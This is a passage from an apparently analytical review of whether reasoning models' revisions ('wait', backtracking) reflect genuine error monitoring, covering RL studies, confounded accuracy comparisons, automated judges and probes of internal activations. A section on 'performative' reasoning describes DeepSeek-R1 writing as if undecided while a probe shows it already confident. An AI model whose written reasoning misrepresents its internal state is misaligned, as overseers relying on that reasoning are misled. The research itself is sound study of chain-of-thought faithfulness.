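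Kumar and colleagues' remedy had two stages. The first stage trained the model's second answer while keeping its first answer close to what the original model would have given, so that the model couldn't succeed just by improving its first answer. The second stage trained both answers and added a bonus proportional to the change in score between them. Turning a wrong answer into a right one therefore earned more reward than repeating a right one, and changing a right answer to a wrong one brought an extra penalty. After this training, the second answer was about 4 points better than the first.

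This is a reward for revision, which R1-Zero never received. The two results concern different situations, though they seem to conflict. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the model had already finished an answer when it was asked to review it. In a reasoning trace, the model can go back before it has settled on an answer, so it can abandon a bad line of reasoning with little loss and no risk of spoiling a finished answer. R1-Zero also had a far longer trace to work with. The 2024 result is still a case in which rewarding correct answers discouraged revision, much as it discouraged the "wait" that Kou and colleagues seeded.

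### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects them

Much of this evidence is part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each question. Trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts was large.

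If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A base model with $p=0.02$ usually fails on a single attempt but has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. By this measure, training had made frequent some good solutions that the base model could already find occasionally, and had lost some others. If the same is true of revision, a trained model's successful backtracking is mostly backtracking that its base model would sometimes have done.

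Kou and colleagues list several findings that qualify this picture. *ProRL* (2025) suggests that much longer training can extend the set of problems a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2026) found in controlled training pipelines that what reinforcement learning can extend depends on the model's pretraining and mid-training data. Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, describe self-verification emerging under zero-RL in a model with a trillion parameters. Kou and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues don't report how often the base model already used the marker, so we can't tell whether training created the behaviour or made it more common.

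The disagreement about revision is partly about how rare a behaviour can be and still count as something the model could already do. General-Reasoner's base model wrote one "wait" in 434,190 tokens. Someone on Yue's side can say that the behaviour was already there and that training selected it. The other side can answer that a text generator gives almost any string some small probability, so by that standard no behaviour could ever be new. A better question is whether the base model did anything useful after the rare times it wrote "wait". Evidence from OLMo-2 suggests that a model can be capable of this and still rarely start. Essential AI's experiment suggests that OLMo-2 often would have gone on to do something useful, but Kou and colleagues found that its 7-billion-parameter base seldom wrote the word and that its fine-tuned successors never did.

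### What an inherited habit can still be

This evidence contradicts the strong form of the claim that R1-Zero taught itself to reconsider. Its base model already wrote "wait" and "let's try again", and in the open models whose history researchers can trace, "wait" nearly always came from training data.

Revisions may still reflect noticed mistakes even if a model copied the phrasing. People also pick up "hang on" from other people, and a person who says it may well have noticed a mistake. The model could even have learned some error monitoring along with the words. In human writing, "wait, that's wrong" tends to follow an actual mistake, so a network would predict the phrase better if it could tell when a mistake had just occurred. Pretraining therefore rewards some sensitivity to errors. Imitating another model's traces gives a similar incentive, but only to the extent that the other model's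 "wait" followed errors.

The history of the words also doesn't show when a model revises or what it does next, which the three accounts disagree about most. Kou and colleagues cite work by Venhoff and colleagues (2026) suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. If so, even if a model had every phrase and routine of revision before reinforcement learning, that training could still contribute the timing that separates a monitor from a habit. Bratman's kind of intention would also require a plan the model was committed to, a reason to give it up, and later steps that follow the new plan. "Wait, 2 is 2/1" has none of these, but all of them might be present when another model writes "wait", drops a failing method and stays with its replacement, even if both models learned the word from the same mid-training text.

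## Whether traces that contain revision are more often correct

The obvious way to test whether revision repairs mistakes is to compare how often traces with and without a revision reach the right answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a Princeton study, made this comparison with more than a million traces. In the study's main model, 2.57% of traces with a revision were right, against 16.44% of traces without one. Most of this gap comes from which problems the model was working on when it revised, so the gap is not strong evidence that revision is useless or harmful.

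### What the study counted

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO separately on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics, and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They took 20 checkpoints from each run and had each checkpoint answer every test question for its task eight times at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is). The tests had 130 clues, 500 MATH-500 problems and 500 Rush Hour boards, which gave 723,200 traces in total. They also collected 160,000 mathematics traces each from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

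They looked for what they call a reasoning shift, which is narrower than revision in general. The trace had to contain a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that", and GPT-4o had to judge that the text after it rejected or changed the earlier plan. Rechecking a step and keeping it did not count, and neither did changing course without such a phrase. By this standard, 6.31% of all traces contained a shift.

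They reserve "aha moment" for something rarer, which they define for a problem $q$ and a checkpoint $k$. Write $P_i(\checkmark\mid q)$ for the chance that checkpoint $i$ solves the problem, and $P_i(S\mid q)$ for the chance that its trace contains a shift. An aha moment requires

$$P_i(\checkmark\mid q)<\delta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad P_i(S\mid q)<\delta_2 \quad\text{for every earlier } i<k,$$

$$P_k(\checkmark\mid q,S)-P_k(\checkmark\mid q)>\delta_3.$$

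The detector flags a sample when all earlier checkpoints nearly always failed the problem and seldom shifted on it, and the traces with a shift at checkpoint $k$ are correct more often than that checkpoint's traces overall. All three thresholds were one eighth by default. Across all tasks, the detector flagged 1.79% of samples.

With eight attempts per problem, a single trace can determine whether revision appears to improve accuracy on that problem. One published example asks for the minimum of $\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac4c+\frac{16}d$ when four positive numbers add up to 1. One of the eight attempts reached an infinite value, noted that this could not be a minimum, switched to a standard inequality and got the correct answer, 64. The other seven failed, so the example has a "gain" of 87.5 points. Another published example is counted as correct although its recorded answer is $-1/27$ and the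 correct answer is 27, so either the scoring or the printed record has errors.

These events are also rare partly because of how they are defined. If a model's early checkpoints already revise on a problem, later revisions on that problem can't count as aha moments, however well the model learns to revise. R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait", so the definition would exclude some of the behaviour that started the dispute.

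### Hard problems attract revision

Revision can help on every kind of problem and still look harmful overall. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at easy problems and 1,000 at hard ones, and revises much more often on the hard ones:

| Problems | With revision | Right | Without revision | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Hard | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
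| All | 600 | 220 (36.7%) | 1,400 | 910 (65.0%) |

Revised traces do five points better in both rows but 28 points worse in the total, because five sixths of them come from hard problems. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and they call the variable that causes it, here difficulty, a confounder.

The headline comparison in the Princeton study is an extreme case of this problem. The small model shifted in 14.3% of its Rush Hour traces, 2.6% of its mathematics traces and 1.2% of its crossword traces. As a result, about 83% of its shifted traces come from Rush Hour, a puzzle it almost never solved with or without a shift. If the traces without a shift had contained the same mix of tasks as the shifted ones, only about 5.2% of them would have been right, not 16.44%. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the 13.9-point gap. Within single tasks, shifted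 traces did worse in mathematics, where 14.4% were right against 32.7% of the others, but better in crosswords, at 20.1% against 9.6%.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Difficulty also varies within mathematics, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro dealt with this by regression. They fitted a model of the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})}=\alpha_{q}+\beta\cdot\text{temperature}+\gamma\cdot\text{shift},$$

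in which every problem $q$ has its own constant $\alpha_q$, known as a fixed effect. The constant absorbs how hard the problem is, so $\gamma$ depends only on comparisons between attempts at the same problem. The table gives the raw gap in accuracy between traces with and without a shift, and the average gap that remains in the regression.

| Model and task | Raw gap (points) | Gap with fixed effects (points) | p-value |
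|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | +10.5 | +3.3 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | −18.4 | −8.3 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | −0.02 | −0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | −37.9 | −8.3 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | −17.6 | −5.3 | below 0.001 |

The mathematics gaps shrink by more than half, and by almost four fifths for Qwen2.5-7B, but they remain negative for all three models. The two columns are not perfectly comparable because the regression averages over all traces, including those on problems that a model always or never solves, where a shift can't make any difference. The negative gap also persists with training. In a version of the regression that controls for the training step, shifts at the highest temperature are associated with a loss of 6.2 points in mathematics and 3.1 in crosswords.

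The same set of regressions unintentionally illustrates confounding. The regression on the two larger models together gives a gap of −14.6 points, much worse than the gap for either model alone. Llama shifted more than three times as often as Qwen2.5-7B and was also weaker at mathematics. The pooled regression has a constant for each problem but apparently none for each model, so Llama's weakness at mathematics appears as an effect of the shifts.

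#### What the fixed effects leave in

Two attempts at the same problem can still differ in how well they were going before the model revised. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem, and 40 of them contain a slip halfway through. The model revises in 30 of those 40 and in 6 of the 60 sound attempts. Suppose also that revising repairs 40% of the slips the model tries to fix and never damages a sound attempt, and that an unrevised slip always leads to a wrong answer.

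Of the 36 revised attempts, 18 (50%) end up right: 12 that contained an error and were repaired, and 6 that were sound before revision. Of the 64 unrevised attempts, 54 (84%) are right. A regression with problem fixed effects would show a large negative effect of revision, even though revision raises the model's success rate on this problem from 60% to 72%. Revised traces do worse because the model mostly revises attempts that have already gone wrong.

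A remaining gap of five to eight points is therefore hard to interpret. Shifts may lower accuracy, or they may happen mostly when a trace is already going wrong. The gap is weak evidence against one version of the habit account, in which a model revises at random moments and the revisions make no difference. If that were true, revised and unrevised attempts at the same problem would be equally accurate. But a habit of revising after messy expressions would also produce the gap.

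D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also split the traces by entropy, meaning the average uncertainty about the next token over the whole response. Among the 80% of the small model's mathematics traces with the lowest entropy, shifted traces were 22.9 points less accurate than the rest. Among the 20% with the highest entropy, the gap was 7.4 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the regression. This is roughly what one would expect if shifts are a sign of trouble, because a change of plan in an otherwise confident trace suggests that something has gone wrong, while among uncertain traces, many of those without shifts have also run into problems.

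Another result fits that reading less well. In mathematics, the odds of a shift fell by about 42% for each standard deviation of extra entropy, although in crosswords they doubled. If shifts were a response to doubt, one would expect them to increase with entropy in both. However, entropy was averaged over each whole response, which could hide a single step where the model was very unsure in an otherwise confident trace.

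The paper concludes that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a mechanism for self-correction. The first claim is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because a mechanism that detects trouble and sometimes fixes it would produce the same negative gap in accuracy. In a separate experiment, an outside instruction to reconsider did raise the small model's mathematics accuracy.

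### The answer before and after

Comparing the first and final answers within the same trace avoids much of this difficulty. *First Try Matters* examines 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and a program checked each of those answers. The paper counts everything after the first such answer as reflection. If reflection corrects mistakes, the final answer should be right more often than the first.

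Accuracy rose slightly from the first candidate answer to the last, by 1.4 to 3.5 points averaged over the five problem sets, while reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. More than 90% of the steps from one candidate answer to the next kept the same answer or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

| Model | All five sets, first → final | MATH-500, first → final | AIME 2024, first → final |
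|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (a later version of R1) | 89.1% → 90.6% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 89.6% → 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% → 84.7% | 92.2% → 97.4% | 81.7% → 82.1% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% → 81.2% | 93.1% → 96.2% | 72.5% → 72.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% → 64.4% | 85.2% → 90.8% | 53.3% → 52.1% |

On MATH-500, 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers were wrong, and its net gain of 5.2 points equals two thirds of those errors. The proportion was the same for R1-0528. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B recovered only about 2% of its wrong first answers and R1-0528 about 4%. On these figures, the strong models corrected most of their errors on easy problems and almost none on hard ones. The 2% share for corrective steps combines both results with the many first answers that needed no correction.

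Some of the apparent repairs on MATH-500 may be extraction errors. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for a first answer, the trace appears to go from wrong to right even though the model corrected nothing. People who checked 426 of the extracted answers accepted 94%, and the 6% error rate is about as large as the gains in question. However, an experiment on Qwen3-8B supports the overall size of the effect. When a small detector stopped the model at its first answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, a drop close to the 3.5 points that reflection had seemed to add.

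The extractor also recorded every restatement of an answer, even a line that only repeats it in a box, so the 90% figure includes an unknown number of cases in which the model re-examined nothing. R1-0528 stated 6.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 but only 3.0 on the much harder AIME 2025, which *First Try Matters* calls counterintuitive. Restatement may explain some of this pattern, but a model that checked its work when it had reason for doubt would presumably state more candidates on the harder problems, so the pattern is some evidence for habit.

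A larger limitation is that the method ignores revision before the first complete answer. R1-0528 wrote nearly 12,000 tokens on a typical AIME 2025 problem before it stated any answer, and a "first try" of that length could contain a dozen abandoned approaches. On hard problems, backtracking would help most at this stage. *First Try Matters* shows that rechecking a finished answer adds little on such problems, but it does not show how much the earlier revisions contributed.

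#### What training improved

*First Try Matters* also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points, and reflection added only 0.1 of a point to that gain. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning therefore did not noticeably improve how either model checked its finished answers. Unlike R1-Zero, however, both models had first been trained on another model's reasoning traces.

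Training on examples of successful correction did not help either. The researchers fine-tuned two ordinary models on 6,000 problems, varying how many of the worked traces contained a wrong answer that was then corrected. Whether that share was 0% or 100%, the models corrected a wrong candidate answer about 4% to 6% of the time. Models evidently learn to imitate the look of self-correction from such traces more easily than they learn to correct themselves, as Kambhampati's group would predict.

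### Models and prompts that favour the negative result

The small model in the Princeton study is a poor stand-in for R1-Zero. Training raised its accuracy from 31% to 35% on MATH-500, from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords, and from 0% to 0.01% on Rush Hour. It belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, and many models in that family rarely write "wait". In mathematics it trained on a plain reward for right answers, but the crossword reward included a term that grew with the length of the reasoning, and the Rush Hour reward gave partial credit.

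The prompts also included instructions to revise, which DeepSeek had deliberately avoided. The crossword prompt instructed the model to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if any check failed. The mathematics prompt instructed it to repeat its steps whenever it spotted an error. A model that follows such instructions will revise when something has failed, so revision will be linked to failures in the data before training has any effect.

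D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but their paper has inconsistent figures for how often R1 shifted on MATH-500. The rate is 0.00 to 0.25% of traces in the discussion of the results and 4.96% in the main table. The counts by temperature in an appendix (188, 207, 204 and 194 shifts, each out of 4,000 traces) also give 4.96%, so the lower figures are probably left over from an earlier draft. If the 4.96% figure is right, 20.4% of R1's shifted traces were correct, compared with 54.3% of the others.

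R1's overall accuracy, about 53%, is more worrying. In *First Try Matters*, R1-0528 solved 98.4% of the same problems, and even a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.8%. The likely cause is that the prompt stated a hard limit of 750 output tokens. Without such a limit, R1-0528 used about 2,200 tokens on these problems before it reached a first answer. A tight limit also directly disadvantages revision, because a model that abandons one approach has fewer tokens left to finish another.

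### Whether an automated judge can recognise a revision

GPT-4o produced the Princeton labels because a million traces are too many for people to read. It received at most the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning, perhaps a thousand tokens. Its instructions included the line "Be conservative; these events are rare", which weakens the finding that shifts are rare.

Raw agreement between judges means little for an event this uncommon. Two judges who each flagged a random 2.65% of traces would agree on about 95% of them, nearly always by both saying no. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa,

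$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With five differently worded prompts, GPT-4o agreed with itself at a kappa of between 0.66 and 0.77. Against the majority vote of human volunteers it reached 0.79, but on only 20 traces. The volunteers agreed with one another at just 0.42, so people given the same definition often disagree about what a change of plan is.

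When real shifts are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most of the judge's "shifted" labels wrong. If 10 traces in 1,000 contain a real shift and the judge finds all of them but also flags 2% of the rest, about 20 of its 30 labels are wrong. The accuracy measured for "shifted" traces would then mostly reflect traces without a shift.

The paper's robustness check suggests a problem of this kind. It compares GPT-4o's labels with those of a cruder detector that flags any trace containing a listed phrase. Since GPT-4o's label also requires an explicit phrase, the cruder detector should flag at least about as many traces. It flagged 1.2% of the small model's mathematics traces at the highest temperature, but in the main analysis GPT-4o flagged 2.2% at the same setting. The two analyses must have used different traces or different rules.

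Automated judges can also get a trend backwards. Kou and colleagues took 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some from the base model and some from the end of its reinforcement learning, and had a panel of trained annotators label them without knowing which were which. The weighted rate of revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training according to the panel's labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to those of the study's main automated judge. That judge's sentence-level agreement with the panel was respectable (kappa 0.64). Its main error was labeling sentences from the base model as revisions when the panel did not. A second automated judge's labels showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the panel's result.

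Sixty sentences is a small sample, and the panel settled its labels by discussion, so we can't tell how much its members would have disagreed working alone. But one clear reversal is enough to show that agreement on single items doesn't guarantee a correct trend. The Princeton finding that shifts do not become more common with training depends on GPT-4o making the same kinds of mistakes at every checkpoint, which 20 human-labelled traces can't test. The within-trace comparison in *First Try Matters* is more reliable, because finding a stated answer is easier than recognising a change of mind, and a program can check whether the answer is right.

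### Why accuracy can't settle the question of intention

Even if better measurements showed revision to be useless, that would not rule out intention, because people often try to do things and fail, or take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Someone who goes back to make sure the front door is locked is checking it intentionally, even though they nearly always find it locked. When four fifths of first answers are right, even a conscientious checker will mostly confirm them. On the hardest problems, it may also notice errors that it can't fix. A low success rate would be evidence against intention only if the model kept revising in the same way where revising plainly did not help it reach its goal.

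Proof that revision improves accuracy wouldn't settle the question either, because revision can improve accuracy even when it doesn't depend on whether the first answer was wrong. Suppose a program solves every problem three times, prints "wait" between attempts and reports the most common answer. It would sometimes replace a wrong first answer with a right final one, which would look like self-correction in a before-and-after comparison, even though it prints "wait" just as often after correct attempts as after incorrect ones.

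## What internal activity shows at the moment of revision

A program that prints "wait" between unrelated attempts can produce the same text as a model that has found a mistake, so several groups have looked for the difference inside the network. At each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. If a model's preferred answer changes before it writes "wait", or if its confidence in the answer falls, those activations must change too.

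### How a probe reads a coming answer

Researchers train a probe on the activations while leaving the network itself alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations $h$ by a learned list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and turns the result into a probability:

$$P(\text{the answer is right}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives about 88%. To find the weights, researchers record activations from many traces, label each with the thing they want to predict, and fit the weights to the labels. They then test the probe on questions that were not used in the fitting.

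A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. If a trace contains the number 496, a probe could probably learn to read from the activations that the number is even, whether or not the solution depends on that. Similarly, a probe might detect signs that an answer is wrong, such as an awkward fraction, while the computation that makes "wait" more or less likely does not depend on them. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

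### When R1 settles on an answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to track which answer a model was heading towards throughout its trace. They studied GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and a later version of DeepSeek-R1. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, but the study did not compare them with their base models. Every question had four options, and the probe had to predict which one the model would eventually choose, right or wrong.

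A linear probe on single tokens mostly failed. On R1 it predicted 32% of the final choices, when chance was about 28%. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token, did far better. In simplified form, it computes a weighted average of the activations up to token $t$,

$$\bar h_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_jh_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le t}a_j=1,$$

and predicts the choice from $\bar h_t$. Averaged over all positions in the traces, it was right 88% of the time. The likely reason for the difference is that the network represents its current answer at certain tokens only.

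A capable probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. Boppana and colleagues checked for this by training the same probe on random labels. It did no better than chance, but no probe could have, because random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions. Forced answering is more reassuring because it needs no probe. Boppana and colleagues cut a trace off at some point, added text that ended the reasoning and opened the answer, and recorded the probability that the model gave each of the four answer letters. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace up to the same point and name the option, if any, that the text seemed to have settled on.

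On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam-style questions from 57 subjects that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering identified R1's final choice early in the trace, well before Gemini could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between the rates at which the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rise over a trace, where 0 means the rates are equal. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was much smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

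Reasoning has been called "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but goes on writing as if it were undecided. In one example, R1 was given a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. A probe of R1's internal activity put its confidence in option B above 90% before its reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

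Part of the gap on MMLU arises because Gemini was instructed not to solve the question and to give no prediction rather than guess early. The gap also depends on how hard the questions are for the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model apparently needs the text to reach an answer that R1 can recall almost at once.

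### Revision in confident and less confident traces

If some revisions were performative, a model would sometimes write "wait" even when its confidence in its answer was high. Boppana and colleagues therefore checked whether revisions were rarer in traces where the model was confident throughout, meaning that the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. They used Gemini to mark "inflection points", the steps (paragraphs) in which the model corrected itself, had a new insight or questioned its earlier reasoning.

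| Model, on MMLU | Traces confident throughout | Inflection points per step in those traces | Inflection points per step in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 124 of 514 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

R1's rate of inflection points in confident traces was a little under half its rate in the others. Most of its inflection points were reconsiderations. Backtracking was rare, at 0.001 per step in confident traces and 0.003 in the others.

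The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large belief shifts. A halved rate is much weaker than that. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, so if a share $f$ of all steps belonged to confident traces,

$$0.020f+0.045(1-f)=0.038,$$

which gives $f\approx0.28$. Confident traces then contained about $0.28\times0.020/0.038\approx15\%$ of the inflection points, or roughly one in seven. The other traces didn't all show large shifts either. One that began at 85% confidence and climbed steadily to 99% would be among them.

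The comparison also doesn't show whether low confidence led to revision or the reverse, because traces are classed as confident based partly on what happens after the model revises. If "wait" appeared at random but tended to lower the model's confidence, traces containing it would often drop out of the confident group, leaving that group with fewer revisions.

In one of the paper's examples, a question about Python 3, R1 had reached 90% confidence in an option that fits Python 2. At step 38 it turned to the differences between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading switched to another option. The trace counts as less confident, even though R1's confidence was high shortly before it revised.

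Difficulty may again be a confounder, since R1 is less confident on harder questions and may have a habit of writing "hmm" on them. But the result is evidence against the simplest version of the habit explanation, in which "wait" appears at random and changes nothing. If that were true, the rates would be about equal in both groups.

### Whether the doubt comes before the word

The order of events could distinguish between the accounts better than these rates can. Both monitoring and intention require some sign of doubt in the network before the model writes "wait". If the model writes the word out of habit, any change in its answer would come afterwards, as a result of the text that follows the word.

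Boppana and colleagues looked for belief shifts, which they define as a 20% change in the leading answer's probability between two consecutive steps. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they report in the main text that inflection points tended to come before shifts. In an appendix, however, they report that on MMLU a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts within ten steps, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. The results also changed substantially with window length and shift size, and they conclude that there is no consistent order.

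Even if a belief shift consistently follows the word "wait", that order is compatible with monitoring. Someone who doubts a sum may say "wait", check it, and change the answer only after finding a mistake. Researchers looking for large shifts could easily miss the mild doubt that started the check. "Wait" is also often the first word of a paragraph, so measurements made one paragraph at a time can't show whether a change within that paragraph came before or after the word.

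Some uses of "wait" may come before a shift in the model's answer and others after it, which would help explain the mixed results. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts them by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Those before the jump tend to extend or reconsider the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually", while those after it tend to verify or restate, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

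Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar division in three open models. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and made the model answer at that point. Confidence usually rose in a single jump, and in the MATH-500 traces of GPT-OSS 20B the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. In many traces, the model reached at least one confident guess before the boundary and later dropped it. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). After the boundary, the models often kept hedging and rechecking, but this hardly affected the answer.

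The abandoned guesses are good evidence that these models really change their answers partway through. The lack of change after the boundary is less informative, because the method locates the boundary in hindsight. If a late recheck had overturned the answer, the largest jump would probably have come at or after that recheck. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. They use "commitment" to mean only that the forced answer has stopped changing, which is much less than Bratman means by the word.

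Researchers also trained a probe to tell a passing guess from a final answer. On GPT-OSS 20B, it labeled an answer as final too early in only 6% of MATH-500 traces. The model may therefore already distinguish the guesses it will abandon from those it will keep. But many traces contained no passing guess, so the 6% figure doesn't show how well the probe worked on the traces that did.

### Signals that an answer is wrong

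If a model monitors its own answers, its internal activity must differ between right and wrong ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this difference in five distilled R1 models and in QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning. They split reasoning traces at paragraphs containing phrases such as "wait" or "double-check" and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the answer reached in each piece as right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict that label from the activations at the end of the piece.

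The probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 0.84 on MATH problems but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on grade-school arithmetic scored 0.56 on the puzzles. The probe therefore captures useful information about correctness in mathematics, but it isn't a general error detector. On MATH, some of that information was present before the model had written its answer, and it became clearer as the answer approached.

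The model made poor use of this signal. When Zhang and colleagues stopped it at the first answer that the probe rated at least 90% likely to be right, it used 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%. The model reached about seven answers per problem, and about 77% of them were right, so most of its new attempts must have followed a correct answer. This looks more like habit than well-tuned monitoring, although some checking of right answers is reasonable.

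Every piece except the last ends just before a revision marker, so these data can't show whether a low score makes the marker more likely. To test that, researchers would need to compare these pieces with answers after which the model continued without a marker.

A probe can also predict errors by detecting that a problem is hard. Yuan, Su and colleagues tested for this in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In four ordinary models, wrong attempts received higher error scores on average, though only slightly higher in one of them (0.50 against 0.45). In the only reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, right attempts received higher scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and the comparison covered only 14 problems.

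Their probe was also bad at choosing among several attempts at one problem. Given twelve attempts by the small model Qwen2.5-3B, it picked a correct one 62% of the time, compared with 56% for picking at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. The same kind of probe scored 0.95 on that model when comparing attempts at different problems. Much of that score probably reflects problem difficulty, so the paper's claim that models "internally detect their own reasoning errors" needs stronger support. Detecting an error also may not be enough to correct it. When Yuan and colleagues had two ordinary models retry only the problems they had got wrong, accuracy rose by one percentage point.

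### What builds up before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) compared a distilled Llama model with its base model, using a tool that breaks their activations down into 32,768 features, or recurring patterns. They estimated how much each feature, just before "wait" appeared, raised or lowered the word's probability. The features that raised it most were usually active in passages of backtracking. Some of those that lowered it were active when the model restarted its reasoning. Others were active when it was finishing, for instance on a final answer, so "wait" seems to be an alternative to finishing at these points.

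Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, examined the network layer by layer at the position just before "Wait". In layers 8 to 15 of the 28-layer R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they found a direction that distinguished prompts asking for detailed reasoning from prompts asking for concise reasoning. They also used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to see which words that layer makes likely. Words such as "but", "however", "so" and "therefore" became prominent in layers 16 to 21, and "Wait" itself became likely only in later layers. They interpret this sequence as a human-like progression from "latent monitoring" to open self-reflection.

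The measurements don't establish this. A preference for detailed answers doesn't indicate that anything is wrong, and a habit of writing at length could build up through the same layers. Both studies also measured what comes before the word only where the model wrote it, so neither compares those places with equally awkward ones where the model carried on.

*Understanding Aha Moments* reports that in distilled models, sentences such as "Wait" or "Is that possible?" tend to have a lower average token probability than the rest of the trace. The paper interprets this as uncertainty, but token probability measures how predictable the wording is, and it can be low because many phrasings are plausible, even when the model assigns high probability to one answer.

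Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, came closer to finding a checking mechanism. They trained a model on Countdown using R1's training method and found weights that encode words such as "success" and "incorrect". They traced its self-checking mainly to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. The base model has similar components, so reinforcement learning probably didn't create them from scratch. However, checking in Countdown is unusually simple because the model only has to compare its result with a target stated in the question.

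### Changing an answer without words

Some models can change their answer without writing anything. Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, passes its activations repeatedly through the same four layers before it produces a token. Its training varied the number of passes at random, so the output layers can turn the state after any pass into a prediction. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, gave it 260 four-option questions and recorded its preferred option after each of 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, but a different option later led for at least three in a row and became the final answer.

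The model reversed its answer in 32% of instances. Asked what starfish are classified as, for example, it first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". In 72% of reversals, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which Cui and Ye interpret as rejecting a superficial match. They give the chance level as 25%, but a third seems fairer because all the abandoned answers in their table come from the three wrong options. The observed 72% is far above both figures.

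The model also settled on an answer sooner when the wrong options were obviously unrelated to the question, and it remained uncertain through all 30 passes when none of the options was right.

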